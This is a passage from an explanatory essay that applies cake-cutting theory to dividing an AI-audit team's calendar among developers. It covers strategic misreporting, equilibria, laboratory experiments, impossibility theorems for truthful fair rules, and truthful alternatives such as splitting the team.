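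Leaving a scarce team idle is also hard to defend, and the trimming in the example is a ninth of the calendar. But the team can still work during unallocated time, as long as none of the claimants gets it. Since the trimming falls between Alder's stretch and Birch's, the team could use part of it for the changeover and for writing up its findings on Alder. It could spend longer leftovers on openly available models whose developers never asked for an audit, as METR has done with DeepSeek's and Qwen's.

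## How a developer gains by misstating its needs

So far we have assumed that every developer tells the operator what its weeks of audit time are really worth to it. A developer that knows something about its rivals can often get more by misreporting these values, and none of the procedures described above prevents this. How much an operator should worry depends on whether the developer gains by lying, whether honest developers lose anything the procedure guarantees them, and whether the final division is still fair by everyone's true values, which it can be even when the developer gains a lot.

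### Cutting at a rival's halfway point

Suppose Birch and Cedar share the calendar by cut-and-choose, and Birch cuts. Birch values the stretches 0–4 and 4–12 at 60 points each, so an honest Birch cuts at 4. Cedar takes the later part, which it values at 80, and Birch gets 60.

Now suppose Birch knows that Cedar values all weeks equally. Cedar will take the later part whenever the cut comes before 6, so Birch cuts at 5.9, half a working day before that point. Cedar gets 5.9–12, worth 61 points to it, and Birch gets 0–5.9, worth 60 + 19 = 79. By cutting even closer to 6, Birch can get as near to 80 as it likes.

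Cedar has lost 19 points compared with honest play, but it still has more than its fair share of 60, and neither developer envies the other. Birch has taken the surplus that normally goes to the chooser. Choosing is better than cutting when developers are honest, but a cutter that knows its rival's preferences has the better role.

The lie is a gamble if Birch is unsure about Cedar. Should Cedar take the earlier part after all, Birch gets 5.9–12, which it values at only 41. In general, suppose Birch cuts so that one part is worth v points to it, with v above 60, and expects to get that part with probability p. Its average gain over an honest cut is:

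p · v + (1 − p) · (120 − v) − 60 = (2p − 1)(v − 60)

This is positive whenever p is above one half. A developer that cares only about its average result therefore gains by lying whenever it will probably guess correctly which part its rival will take. A developer that must avoid a bad quarter would want better odds before lying.

The gain can be much larger than 19 points. If Birch wanted only weeks 1–4, an honest cut at 2 would give it 60 points, while a cut at 5.9 would give it all 120. Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, prove that under each of cut-and-choose, last diminisher, the moving knife, Even-Paz and Selfridge-Conway, for some preferences, an honest claimant among n gets only 1/n of the cake but could get almost all of it by lying.

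### Letting the knife run on

If all three developers call honestly in a moving-knife procedure, Alder calls at 2 and gets 40 points. But Birch won't call until 2⅔ and Cedar won't call until 4. If Alder knows this, it can wait until just before 2⅔ and get nearly 53.3 points.

If Alder calls at 2.6, it gets 52 points. Birch then reaches 40 points at 5.9 and takes 2.6–5.9, leaving Cedar with 5.9–12, worth 61 points. Birch still gets 40 points, as it did before, so Alder's gain comes from Cedar's surplus.

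If Alder waits too long, Birch calls at 2⅔ and takes 0–2⅔. The rest of the calendar is worth 66.7 points to Alder, which it must share with Cedar. Alder can secure half, or 33.3 points, by calling when the next stretch reaches that value. It may get more if Cedar is slow to call, but it is no longer guaranteed 40 points.

Each extra week that Alder waits before position 4 gains it 20 points if nobody else calls. If a rival does call, each week that Alder has waited lowers the amount it can secure by only 10 points, because the two remaining developers share the loss. Alder therefore gains on average by waiting, even if the chance that nobody else calls is only a little above one in three.

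Lies can also reduce or increase envy. In the honest division, Alder envied Birch by 5 points and Birch envied Cedar by 10. After Alder's lie, only Birch envies anyone, by 1 point. If Birch lies instead, Alder honestly takes 0–2 and Birch waits until 5.9, just before Cedar would call. Birch then has 49 points, and Alder's envy of Birch grows from 5 points to 9.5.

| Procedure and liar | Points if all are honest | Points after the lie |
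|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, Birch lies | Birch 60, Cedar 80 | Birch 79, Cedar 61 |
| Moving knife, Alder lies | Alder 40, Birch 40, Cedar 70 | Alder 52, Birch 40, Cedar 61 |
| Moving knife, Birch lies | Alder 40, Birch 40, Cedar 70 | Alder 40, Birch 49, Cedar 61 |

This kind of lie is especially tempting when an operator reads out dates on a conference call. When the date reaches position 2, Alder knows that calling will bring it exactly 40 points and that silence might bring it more. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) classes the moving knife, last diminisher and cut-and-choose as "obviously manipulable", which means that some lie has a better best case, or a better worst case, than honesty. Asking all developers to submit their marks in writing at the same moment avoids this. If Alder is honest and hasn't heard from the others, it might still be the last one left, with a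 large remainder, so lying no longer has the better best case. But if Alder already knows Birch's plans, it can still lie by writing 2.6.

### A lie that needs no inside knowledge

In cut-and-choose, a developer that knows nothing about the other has little reason to lie, because a cutter that moves its cut away from the point where it values both parts equally always risks getting the worse part. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, use this case as the model for a weaker kind of truthfulness, in which every lie that could help might also hurt. They prove that the moving-knife procedure lacks even this property.

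The proof uses a claimant like Cedar, which values all weeks equally. Suppose Cedar falsely reports that weeks 1–2 are worth 15 points each, weeks 3–4 are worth 5 each and the rest are worth 10 each. The total is still 120. Under this false report, any stretch worth 40 points is at least four weeks long, so its true value to Cedar is at least 40 and Cedar does not risk its fair share by lying.

The lie also can't leave Cedar worse off, because it never makes Cedar call earlier than it honestly would. If Cedar would have been the last developer left when honest, it is still last when it lies, and it gets the same remainder. If it would have called sooner when honest, it would have received exactly 40 points, and lying gives it at least that many.

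Cedar sometimes gains by submitting a false table. After Alder takes 0–2, Cedar would call at 6 with its true table and at 7 with the false one. Birch calls at 5, so the false table makes no difference here. But if Birch cared mostly about the last weeks and called after 7, the false table would get Cedar 2–7, worth 50 points, instead of 2–6, worth 40.

Bu and colleagues find a similar lie for Even-Paz with five claimants. The liar always gets at least its 1/n share and sometimes gets more. So a developer's ignorance of its rivals' plans is weaker protection against lying than it seems, at least when the operator uses one of these two procedures and the developer knows of these lies.

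### What an honest developer keeps

None of these lies left an honest developer with less than its fair share. A short argument shows that the same is true of every procedure that guarantees fair shares to honest claimants.

Take a procedure that always gives a proportional division when everyone answers honestly. Suppose claimant i is honest and the others say whatever they like, as long as each one's answers are consistent with each other. For every other claimant j, choose some table of values wⱼ that fits its answers. The operator receives exactly the answers it would have received from an honest i and honest others whose true values were those tables. It therefore gives out the same pieces. The procedure's promise covers that imaginary case, so it includes this line for claimant i:

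Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(C)/n

Only i's own values appear in it, and those are true. Claimant i has its fair share.

If the procedure promises an envy-free division, the same reasoning gives:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Aⱼ), for every j

The argument again uses only i's values, so an honest developer doesn't envy anyone. It doesn't depend on why the other developers answered as they did, so it holds even if they know i's preferences, wait to hear i's answers or conspire against i. It does require consistent answers, which the operator can enforce by correcting contradictions as described earlier.

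The procedure guarantees 40 points as measured by the table a developer submits, not by its real values. If Alder submits a false table, it can therefore end up with only 33.3 points by its real values.

The guarantee covers only a fair share or freedom from envy, and an honest developer can lose everything above that. In cut-and-choose, Cedar fell from 80 points to 61 and had no grounds for complaint under the rules. But in a voluntary pool, a developer that finds out it lost 19 points by being honest may not be honest next time.

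### When everyone plays strategically

If one developer lies, its rivals may start to lie too. Economists study the possible outcomes by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant could gain by changing only its own strategy.

In cut-and-choose, the cutter cuts exactly at the chooser's halfway point. The chooser is then indifferent between the two parts and leaves the cutter the one the cutter prefers. Birch gets 80 points and Cedar 60, and the division is as free of envy as the honest one.

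*An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) studies a family of procedures in which claimants make cuts and choose among marked pieces, and each step depends only on the order of the cuts and on earlier choices. The family includes last diminisher, Even-Paz and Selfridge-Conway. An exact equilibrium may not exist, because the best time to call is often just before a rival, and there is always a slightly later moment that is still before the rival's call. But there is always an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

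In any equilibrium of a proportional procedure, every claimant gets a fair share, meaning at least 1/n. A claimant with less could guarantee itself that share by answering honestly, so it wouldn't have been playing its best strategy. The same argument doesn't show that equilibria of an envy-free procedure are envy-free, because claimants try to get as many points as they can and might accept being envious in exchange for more.

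Brânzei and colleagues construct such a case for Selfridge-Conway, scaled here to 120 points. After the trimming, the developer that chooses first values the best untrimmed piece at 17.1, the trimmed piece at 8.6 and the trimmings at 94.3. The other two already have what they want and don't care how the trimmings are split. If the chooser honestly takes the untrimmed piece, it must later cut the trimmings into three parts and gets only one of them, for a total of 48.6 points. If it takes the trimmed piece instead, the trimmer does the cutting and, in this equilibrium, makes two parts worth 47.1 each to the chooser and one worth nothing. The chooser then gets 55.7 points but envies the original cutter, whose share it values at 64.3.

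Strategic play can also remove envy. In *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Miltersen analyze the moving knife when each claimant sets in advance, for each round, how much the stretch must be worth before the claimant calls. They prove that if every claimant values every part of the cake, every equilibrium is envy-free, although honest play often leaves some claimants envious.

The proof depends on competition between claimants. In every round but the last, the winner must have a rival that would call at the same moment, because otherwise the winner would have waited longer. If the winner drops out, the rival calls in its place and the cut stays where it was. A claimant that envied someone else's stretch could therefore wait for that round, call an instant early and take nearly all of that stretch. In an equilibrium no claimant can gain this way, so none envies another.

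Two of the envy-free divisions described earlier are equilibria for the three developers. Cuts at 2⅔ and 6 give Alder 53.3 points, and cuts at 3 and 7 give it 60. In the second, Birch doesn't call at 2⅔ because it expects 45 points in the next round and won't accept less. There are many other equilibria, and Alder's points range from about 44 to 64. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the developers would reach, and each developer would prefer a different one.

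Brânzei and Miltersen show that every envy-free division into single stretches is an equilibrium under some rule for breaking ties, but the right rule depends on the claimants' preferences, which the operator doesn't know. Under a badly chosen rule there may be no exact equilibrium, though an approximate one that is nearly envy-free exists under any rule. The result can also fail if claimants consider who has already left, as well as the round, when deciding whether to call.

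Other researchers have designed new procedures for strategic claimants. *Strategic divide and choose* (Nicolò and Yu, 2008) aims to keep the fair outcome of cut-and-choose between two claimants without giving either the better role. At each step of its procedure, a claimant receives the part of the cake that it requests and the other concedes, and the equilibrium is envy-free and efficient. For larger groups, Brânzei and colleagues design a procedure whose equilibria are exactly the envy-free divisions that give each claimant one continuous piece. But these are only Nash equilibria, which may depend on threats that a claimant would have no reason to carry out, and it is unclear whether people would reach them.

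All of these results assume that the claimants, here the developers, know each other's preferences in full, though the operator doesn't need to know them. Nicolò and Yu describe preferences as private, but Brânzei and colleagues count Nicolò and Yu's study among those that assume claimants have this knowledge.

### What people did in the laboratory

Kyropoulou and colleagues ran two experiments to test how people behave. In the first, at the University of Essex in 2018, 133 people divided cakes with computer players that always answered honestly, though the participants didn't know this. In the second, in Mannheim and Heidelberg in 2019, 114 people divided cakes with each other. Most participants in both were undergraduates.

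Each cake was a line on a screen, worth 120 points, with the valuable parts marked in green. Participants divided the same cake seven times, with everyone's preferences unchanged. In the first five rounds they saw only their own preferences, and in the last two they also saw everyone else's. The experimenters suggested honest cuts but told participants that other strategies might earn them more or fewer points. Participants earned more money for more points, up to a total of 29 pounds or euros.

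People misreported in at least 40% of cases under every procedure and in up to 85% under some. The Selfridge-Conway procedure was the only one in which people consistently gave more honest answers than dishonest ones. Its complexity may have helped, since people find it harder to manipulate a procedure they can't easily follow.

Participants who lied often scored higher than honest ones when they played against honest computers. Cutters who lied in cut-and-choose averaged 86 points, compared with 60 for honest cutters, and liars in the three-person moving knife averaged 52, compared with 40. With four claimants, however, liars scored lower than honest participants in both the moving knife (19 versus 30) and Even-Paz (22 versus 32). When participants played against other people, liars didn't score significantly higher under any of the six procedures, and in last diminisher they averaged 68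 points, compared with 79 for honest participants. These averages compare different people, some of whom had better roles, so they don't measure exactly how much someone gained by lying.

The table shows the share of cases with envy, averaged over all seven rounds. In the moving-knife procedure, participants marked their cuts simultaneously.

| Procedure | With honest computers | With other people |
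|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, 2 claimants | 7% | 4% |
| Selfridge-Conway, 3 claimants | 29% | 16% |
| Last diminisher, 3 claimants | 49% | 19% |
| Moving knife, 3 claimants | 64% | 24% |
| Even-Paz, 4 claimants | 93% | – |

Cut-and-choose and Selfridge-Conway would have produced no envy if everyone had played honestly, so lies and mistakes caused all the envy under those two procedures, but not all of it under the other three. Selfridge-Conway had a clear advantage over the other three-person procedures in the first experiment, at 28 percentage points. In the second experiment the advantage was only 5 points, and it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for people in the same session influencing each other.

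Participants lied more in later rounds, and there was less envy. In last diminisher with other people, envy fell from 34% of cases in the first round to 9% in the seventh. In the three-person moving knife, it barely changed, from 25% in the first round to 24% in the last, when everyone could see everyone's preferences. This doesn't contradict Brânzei and Miltersen's theorem, because the theorem assumes that everyone values every part of the cake, and each participant valued only some parts.

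Some envy remained partly because many people lied badly. A cutter in cut-and-choose can find the chooser's halfway point by trial and error. If Birch cuts at 5 and Cedar takes the later part, Cedar's halfway point must be after 5. Cutting at 4.5 next time would be a mistake, because Cedar would take the later part again and Birch would get less than before. Only 24% of cutters in the first experiment and 30% in the second never made such a mistake.

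AI developers would probably lie more skilfully than students playing for a few pounds, because they have more at stake and can use a computer to work out the best answer. The experimenters also chose preferences that made lying worthwhile, so the rates of misreporting may be higher than in an ordinary audit pool. But even people with full information often ended up with divisions that left someone envious, which is a good reason not to count on strategic play to remove envy.

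### What developers know about each other's plans

Real developers know some things about each other, whereas the equilibrium theorems need them to know everything and an operator would be safest if they knew nothing. They know when their rivals released past models, and published evaluation reports show roughly when auditors worked on those models. Staff change companies and take what they know with them. Regular meetings under the White House accord might also give its signatories a sense of each other's timetables.

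However, release dates slip, and a company may not know its own date three months ahead. Even a rival that knew the date would have to guess how many points the company gives to each week.

But a developer can gain by lying without knowing the whole table. Birch only needs to guess whether Cedar's halfway point comes before or after the planned cut, and to be right a little more than half the time. Alder needs to know roughly when the first of its rivals will call. Developers are therefore likely to know enough to gain by lying but not enough to reach the fair equilibria, so an operator should expect some of the lies without the envy-free outcomes that theory predicts will accompany them.

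Repeated rounds make the problem worse, because developers learn something about their rivals from each division. In a pool that runs every quarter, Birch could search for Cedar's halfway point one cut at a time, as the participants in the experiments did. But the search is slow, and Cedar's preferences will probably change before it ends. *Nonexploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* describes procedures that prevent a cautious cutter from profiting from what it has learned. For a one-dimensional cake such as a calendar, one of these procedures needs three cuts each time. A simpler precaution is to publish only the final calendar and keep the marks secret. Alder would then learn that Birch got weeks 3–5, but not how early Birch would have called for weeks 1–2.

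### Signs that an operator could see

A single answer can't prove that a developer lied. Birch cuts at 5.9, but some honest developers would make the same cut because they value the two parts equally.

The operator can learn more by comparing developers' answers with their plans. Before the round, it could ask each developer for its expected release date and the weeks when its staff are free, and promise to keep this information confidential. If Birch says it plans to launch in week 5 but cuts at 5.9, it is claiming that the weeks after the launch are worth about as much as those before it. There may be a good reason, such as a second model in development, so the operator should ask before assuming that Birch misstated its needs. After the round, the operator can check whether Birch launched when it said it would, although an honest company may also have had to delay.

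Patterns over several rounds are another sign. Honest marks should fall at varying distances from each other. A developer that keeps stopping the knife a day before the next developer would have called probably knows something about that rival's plans. In Brânzei and Miltersen's equilibria, a rival always calls at the same moment as the winner of each round, so an operator would expect closely matched marks if everyone were playing strategically. But developers with similar release schedules would also produce closely matched marks, and with one round per quarter, collecting even five cases would take more than a year.

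This evidence is too weak to justify penalties, particularly when developers can leave the pool, but it is more useful for choosing a procedure. If marks start to bunch together, or if developers' answers stop matching their launches, the operator should stop reading out dates on a call and collect marks in writing. It should also tell developers that an honest answer protects their fair share and that they can lose it by lying. The experiments suggest that many developers would otherwise lie and end up worse off. When participants divided a cake with three computer players, 56% of their lies left them with less than a fair share.

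## What no truthful procedure can guarantee

With a truthful rule, an operator wouldn't have to look for suspicious patterns, and every developer could report its real preferences without guessing about its rivals. In 2010 four researchers asked whether such a rule could also give every claimant a fair share. Most results since then have been proofs that it can't. Each proof rests on assumptions, however, so an operator that can drop one of them may still find a rule that is both truthful and fair.

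### Procedures that ask questions

Robertson-Webb procedures learn about preferences one answer at a time. In an early result, Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia proved in *How to Cut a Cake Before the Party Ends* that no such procedure can at once be truthful, always produce an envy-free division and keep the number of questions below a limit that depends only on the number of claimants. According to Menon and Larson (2017), in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, the theorem still holds if the limit may also depend on how often the claimants' value densities change. Knowing that a developer's points change at most 11 times in 12 weeks therefore doesn't help an operator avoid the impossibility.

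This leaves open whether a truthful procedure could work if it had to guarantee less than envy-freeness, or if it could ask any number of questions. *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Miltersen) rules out both for procedures that make no random choices, assuming every claimant values every moment of the cake. With two claimants, the same one always gets the entire cake, whatever their preferences. With three or more, every division produced by honest answers leaves at least one claimant with nothing. *Computational Fair Division* (Brânzei, 2015) compares this to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that with three or more candidates, the only truthful way to choose a winner is to let one voter decide.

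The reason is easiest to see in procedures that use only the points developers report, not the dates themselves. Brânzei points out that all the classical procedures are of this kind. Suppose honest answers give both Birch and Cedar some time. Then somewhere on the calendar, a cut made by one of them separates a stretch of Birch's from a stretch of Cedar's. Say Birch made it. Birch could have cut slightly further into Cedar's side and kept its other answers the same. If Cedar's answers also stay the same, the procedure assigns the same stretches with the boundary moved, and Birch gains. A truthful procedure therefore has to give the whole calendar to one developer.

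A truthful procedure also can't give all the time to Birch under some tables and to Cedar under others. Suppose Birch gets everything under one pair of tables, but Cedar gets some time under another. Now suppose Birch's true table is the one from the second pair and Cedar's is the one from the first. If Birch doesn't get everything, it can gain by falsely submitting its table from the first pair. If Birch does get everything, Cedar can gain by falsely submitting its table from the second.

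Brânzei and Miltersen's theorem also covers procedures that take dates into account. With three developers the conclusion is slightly weaker, because a developer with no stake in the result can divide the calendar. For example, Alder could cut the calendar in half, Birch could choose one half, and Cedar could take the other. None of them has a reason to lie, but this is true of Alder only because it never gets any audit time.

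The theorem has three conditions that an operator might not meet:

- The developers make every cut. An operator that makes its own cuts can simply give Birch weeks 1–6 and Cedar weeks 7–12. That is truthful, but it ignores what they want.
- Every developer values every moment. Otherwise the operator could ask Birch to halve the calendar and give Cedar everything, unless Cedar considers one part worthless, in which case Birch gets that part.
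- Everyone sees all the answers. Private emails weaken this condition but don't remove it, because the operator's questions can reveal earlier answers. In cut-and-choose, for instance, the operator has to ask Cedar about the date that Birch named.

### Why one sealed report leaves less room to manipulate

Developers who answer questions in turn can adapt to what others have said. *Cake Cutting*, by Bei, Chen and colleagues, isolates this effect in a model where claimants report complete tables publicly, one after another. It proves that a rule that makes no random choices and hands out all the time that anyone wants cannot be both truthful and envy-free in this setting, even with only two claimants.

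Suppose Alder reports before Cedar, and the rule gives Alder weeks 1–6 and Cedar weeks 7–12 when both say that all weeks are equally good. Alder actually values weeks 1–6 at 20 points each and the later weeks at nothing. Cedar values weeks 1–6 at 13⅓ points each and the later weeks at 6⅔ each. Cedar's fair share is 60 points, but weeks 7–12 are worth only 40 to it, so it must also get at least a week and a half from weeks 1–6. If both are honest, Alder therefore gets at most 90 points.

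Now suppose Cedar plans to say that all weeks are equally good if Alder says so, and to tell the truth otherwise. By lying, Alder gets weeks 1–6 and all 120 points.

Cedar would be foolish to follow this plan, since it ends up with 40 points. But under a truthful rule, honesty has to be the best choice whatever the others do, even if they are foolish. Cedar can't follow such a plan when developers submit sealed tables at the same time, because it doesn't see Alder's table before submitting its own. A rule could therefore be truthful with sealed tables but not when developers report in turn. This left open whether a truthful envy-free rule existed for sealed tables, although Bei and colleagues suspected that none did.

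### No truthful proportional rule, even with sealed tables

Bu and colleagues proved them right, and for proportional rules too. No rule without random choices is both truthful and proportional, even if all of the following hold:

- there are only two claimants;
- each reports its complete table at once, with a value density that is constant within each of finitely many stretches;
- each values every moment;
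- the rule may leave part of the cake unused.

The conclusion is weaker than Brânzei and Miltersen's, because a truthful rule might still give both claimants something. But it applies to a much wider range of rules, including any that an operator could run from a spreadsheet of developers' points.

The proof assumes that such a rule exists and works out what the rule would do in six cases. The table adapts these cases to Birch and Cedar, with new preferences in each. The four numbers are points per week for weeks 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. They don't add up to 120, but only the proportions matter. A fair share is half of a developer's own total.

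| Case | Birch's points per week | Cedar's points per week | Birch gets | Cedar gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1–6 | 7–12 |
| 2 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1, 1, 100, 100 | 1–6 | 7–12 |
| 3 | 50, 50, 100, 100 | 1, 1, 100, 100 | 1–3 and 7–9 | 4–6 and 10–12 |
| 4 | 100, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 100, 100 | 1–3 and 7–9 | 4–6 and 10–12 |
| 5 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 99, 1, 100, 100 | 1–6 | 7–12 |
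| 6 | 100, 1, 2, 1 | 99, 1, 100, 100 | no division works | no division works |

In case 1 each developer needs half of the time, so each gets exactly six weeks. If the rule hands these out in scattered pieces, "weeks 1–6" stands for whatever time Birch got, and the later tables are built around those pieces. The same applies to the smaller blocks in case 3.

In case 2, Birch still needs six weeks, so Cedar gets six at most. Cedar could pretend to value all weeks equally, as in case 1, and get weeks 7–12, which are worth 600 points to it. No other six weeks are worth as much to Cedar, so a truthful rule has to give it weeks 7–12 when it reports its values honestly.

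In case 3, Birch can't get more than six weeks. If it did, it could gain in case 2, where it cares only about length, by submitting its case 3 table. It also needs 450 of its 900 points. If it got less than three weeks from weeks 7–12, it would need two days from weeks 1–6 for every missing day, and its total would exceed six weeks. If it got more than three weeks from weeks 7–12, Cedar would need 100 days from weeks 1–6 for every day it lost, and Birch can't give up that much and still reach 450 points. Each developer therefore gets exactly three weeks from each half of the calendar.

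In case 4 Birch mainly wants weeks 1–3. Cedar's table hasn't changed, so Birch still can't get more than six weeks. Birch could get weeks 1–3 and 7–9 by submitting its case 3 table. Those weeks are now worth 306 points to it, more than any other six, so the rule has to give it those weeks. The remaining weeks are worth 303 points to Cedar, exactly half of its total, so Cedar must get all of them.

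Case 5 works like case 2. Birch needs six weeks, and Cedar could submit its case 2 table to get weeks 7–12, Cedar's best six weeks.

Case 6 combines Birch's table from case 4 with Cedar's from case 5, and this combination produces the contradiction. Birch could pretend to value all weeks equally, as in case 5, and get weeks 1–6, which are worth 303 points to it. A truthful procedure must therefore give Birch at least 303 points when it reports honestly. Everything outside weeks 1–3 is worth only 12 points to Birch, so Birch must get at least 2.91 of those three weeks.

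Cedar needs 450 of its 900 points. It can get at most 3.03 of weeks 7–12, because with more it could have gained in case 4 by submitting its case 6 table. Those weeks give it at most 303 points, and weeks 4–6 add at most 3. The other 144 points have to come from weeks 1–3, which takes about 1.45 weeks. Birch and Cedar together then need more than four weeks from weeks 1–3, which contain only three, so the rule can't exist.

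### Why equal slices escape the theorem

Splitting every week into equal slices is truthful, but it gave Alder, Birch and Cedar their fair shares only because their points are constant within each week, so it is not a counterexample.

Suppose the operator always gives Birch the first half of each week and Cedar the second half. If Birch values the second half twice as much as the first, perhaps because its staff are busy until Wednesday, it gets only a third of the value it places on all the time. This is case 3 of the proof, constructed from the half-weeks the operator assigned.

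The operator could try to adjust the slices by asking when each developer's points change and splitting each stretch between those dates equally. Bu and colleagues show that this rule isn't truthful, because a developer can gain by lying about the dates. Suppose Alder and Cedar share the calendar and Alder gets the earlier half of each stretch. If Alder honestly reports that its points change at position 4, it gets 0–2 and 4–8, worth 60 points. If it claims that all weeks are equally good, there is only one stretch to split, and it gets 0–6, worth 90 points.

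Developers can't tell this lie if the operator accepts only one number per week. If they also don't care which part of a week they get, equal slices are both truthful and envy-free, but they still waste value and require constant changeovers.

The proof has another gap. It covers only two claimants, so it doesn't settle whether a truthful proportional rule could exist for exactly three. This gap does little to help an operator that wants one rule for every round, since only two developers might apply in some quarters.

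### Truthful rules and wasted time

A truthful rule can't fix the inefficiency of equal slices either. Aziz and Ye (2013), in *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations*, note that the only truthful Pareto-optimal rules are dictatorships. They rely on a theorem James Schummer proved in 1996 for separate divisible goods, such as weeks with fixed boundaries, so weekly tables don't help here.

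Bu and colleagues show that the conflict remains even when all developers prefer earlier weeks, or all prefer later ones, and each developer's points change only once. No truthful Pareto-optimal rule can then promise every claimant any fixed share, however small. Their proof needs only three cases. Here is a version for developers who prefer earlier weeks:

1. Birch and Cedar both value all weeks equally. One of them gets the start of the calendar. Suppose it is Cedar, and its first stretch is weeks 1–4.
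2. Birch still values all weeks equally, but Cedar now wants only weeks 1–4. Pareto-optimality gives Birch all of weeks 5–12, since Cedar has no use for them. Cedar must get all of weeks 1–4, because it could get them by submitting its old table.
3. Cedar still wants only weeks 1–4, and Birch now wants them too and places almost no value on the rest. Birch again gets weeks 5–12. These are nearly worthless to it, so any promised share has to include part of weeks 1–4.

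But then the rule isn't truthful, because in the second case Birch could submit its table from the third case and get weeks 5–12 plus part of weeks 1–4.

The proof requires only part of Pareto-optimality, namely that the rule never gives time to a developer that places no value on it while another developer wants it. Menon and Larson calculate that if a proportional rule for n claimants meets this requirement, a claimant can in some cases gain at least about 1/(3n) of the total by lying. For three developers, that is about 13 points out of 120.

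### Almost fair shares

Bu and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can guarantee each of two claimants even 97.4031% of a fair share. If a fair share is 60 points, this rules out a guarantee of 58.5 points but not one of 58. For Cedar, the difference between 58.4 and 60 points is less than one working day.

The theorem therefore rules out only full proportionality and guarantees slightly below it. Bu and colleagues leave open whether a truthful rule with a lower guarantee exists. That question matters to an operator because a promise of 55 points would be acceptable for audits.

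Menon and Larson prove that when each developer must get one unbroken stretch of audit time, a truthful rule that makes no random choices and hands out all the time that someone wants can't guarantee every developer any fixed share, however small.

A simplified version of their argument for two developers shows how large the problem is. Suppose the rule is proportional and gives each developer a single stretch. If Birch and Cedar both value all weeks equally, the rule must cut at position 6. Suppose Birch gets the earlier part. Now suppose Birch actually has 61 of its 120 points in the first half-week and nearly all the rest between then and position 6. Birch could get 0–6 by pretending to value all weeks equally, so a truthful rule must also give it 0–6 when it reports honestly. Cedar, which does value all weeks equally, gets 6–12, worth 60 points to it.

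Cedar can then claim that half of its value lies before position 1. Birch must still get the earlier stretch, because any stretch starting at position 1 or later would give it less than half of its points. The cut must come no later than 1, or Cedar would appear to get less than half. Cedar gets at least 1–12, which is really worth 110 points to it, so it gains 50 by lying.

With more extreme tables the gain approaches 60 points, the most possible under any proportional rule for two developers, because an honest developer already has 60 of the 120 points. A smaller promise reduces the gain only to the same extent. If a single-stretch rule promises each of two developers 30 points, a developer can in some cases gain about 30 by lying.

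This is the most restrictive of the theorems for an audit pool, because changeovers give the operator a good reason to want single visits. Menon and Larson also show that allowing more visits helps. If each of two claimants may get two visits, there is a proportional rule under which neither can gain more than a quarter of the total, or 30 points, by lying.

### Assumptions an operator could drop

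One option is to randomize. Brânzei and Miltersen describe procedures that ask claimants questions, in which honest answers give each claimant the best average result and everyone gets approximately a fair share. Bu and colleagues object that claimants differ in their attitude to risk, that a trustworthy source of randomness is costly, and that someone who does badly in the draw may feel cheated. The last objection is the most serious for an operator that depends on goodwill.

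The operator could also limit what developers may report. The values in Alder's, Birch's and Cedar's tables never rise from one week to the next, and Bu and colleagues have a rule for such tables that is both truthful and envy-free. The rule doesn't suit a developer that prefers later weeks, because the limit would prevent it from reporting that preference.

A stricter limit is to let developers report only which weeks are useful to them. *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong, 2018) gives a truthful, envy-free and Pareto-optimal rule for two such claimants that hands out everything. But the outcome depends on which claimant is assigned which role. If one developer can use all 12 weeks and the other only weeks 1–6, either each gets six useful weeks or the first gets nine and the second three. The paper also proves that no truthful, envy-free rule that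 hands out everything can avoid this dependence or always give each claimant one unbroken stretch. Neither result holds if the operator may leave any part of the calendar unallocated, even weeks that a developer wants. An audit team with other work could use that time.

The theorems also cover cases with developers whose preferences nobody else shares. Bei and colleagues show that if every claimant has at least one twin with the same preferences, a simple rule is envy-free and gives nobody a reason to lie. The rule divides each stretch between consecutive reported dates of change equally among the claimants. Alder can't gain by hiding a change at position 4 if an honest twin reports the same change. But a pool of a few frontier developers is unlikely to contain twins.

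The remaining option is to ask for less than full truthfulness, but requiring only that honesty be a Nash equilibrium is no weaker when tables are sealed, as Bu and colleagues prove. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium if nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. Suppose Alder gains from a lie when Birch and Cedar submit some pair of false tables. Two developers with different preferences could submit the same tables honestly, so Alder would also gain from that lie against honest rivals.

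Limiting what claimants can gain by lying is weaker than ensuring they gain nothing. Bu and colleagues find such a limit unconvincing, because claimants who can gain a little will still lie and their behaviour remains hard to predict. This objection is weaker in an audit pool than in theory, because a developer that can gain at most one point, half a day of Cedar's time, has little reason to risk being caught. But Menon and Larson's rule for two claimants limits the gain only to 30 points, which is far higher.

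Other concessions rely on what developers don't know. Bu and colleagues give proportional rules that make every useful lie risky for a developer that is unsure about its rivals' tables. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* gives a proportional rule under which no lie is obviously better than honesty. Both kinds of rule offer less protection against a developer that has learned a rival's release date.

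## Rules that remove the reason to misstate preferred weeks

The impossibility theorems assume that the whole team works at one company at a time, that developers may report any preferences they like, and that the operator makes no random choices. An operator that drops one of these assumptions can often make honesty each developer's best choice and still treat everyone fairly. The drawback is lost points, idle weeks or extra visits, and its size varies considerably by rule.

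### Splitting the team instead of the calendar

An audit team consists of several people, so it can be in more than one place. With six auditors, the operator can send two to each of Alder, Birch and Cedar for all 12 weeks. Write sᵢ(x) for the fraction of the team that works at developer i at position x. If a third of the team does a third of the work, what developer i gets is worth:

∫ vᵢ(x) · sᵢ(x) dx, taken over C

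When sᵢ(x) is always 1/3, this comes to Vᵢ(C)/3, or 40 points, whatever values are in the developer's table. Each developer also values each of the others' shares at 40 points, so nobody is envious. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2024) calls this the equal division rule and notes that it is truthful because it ignores the reports.

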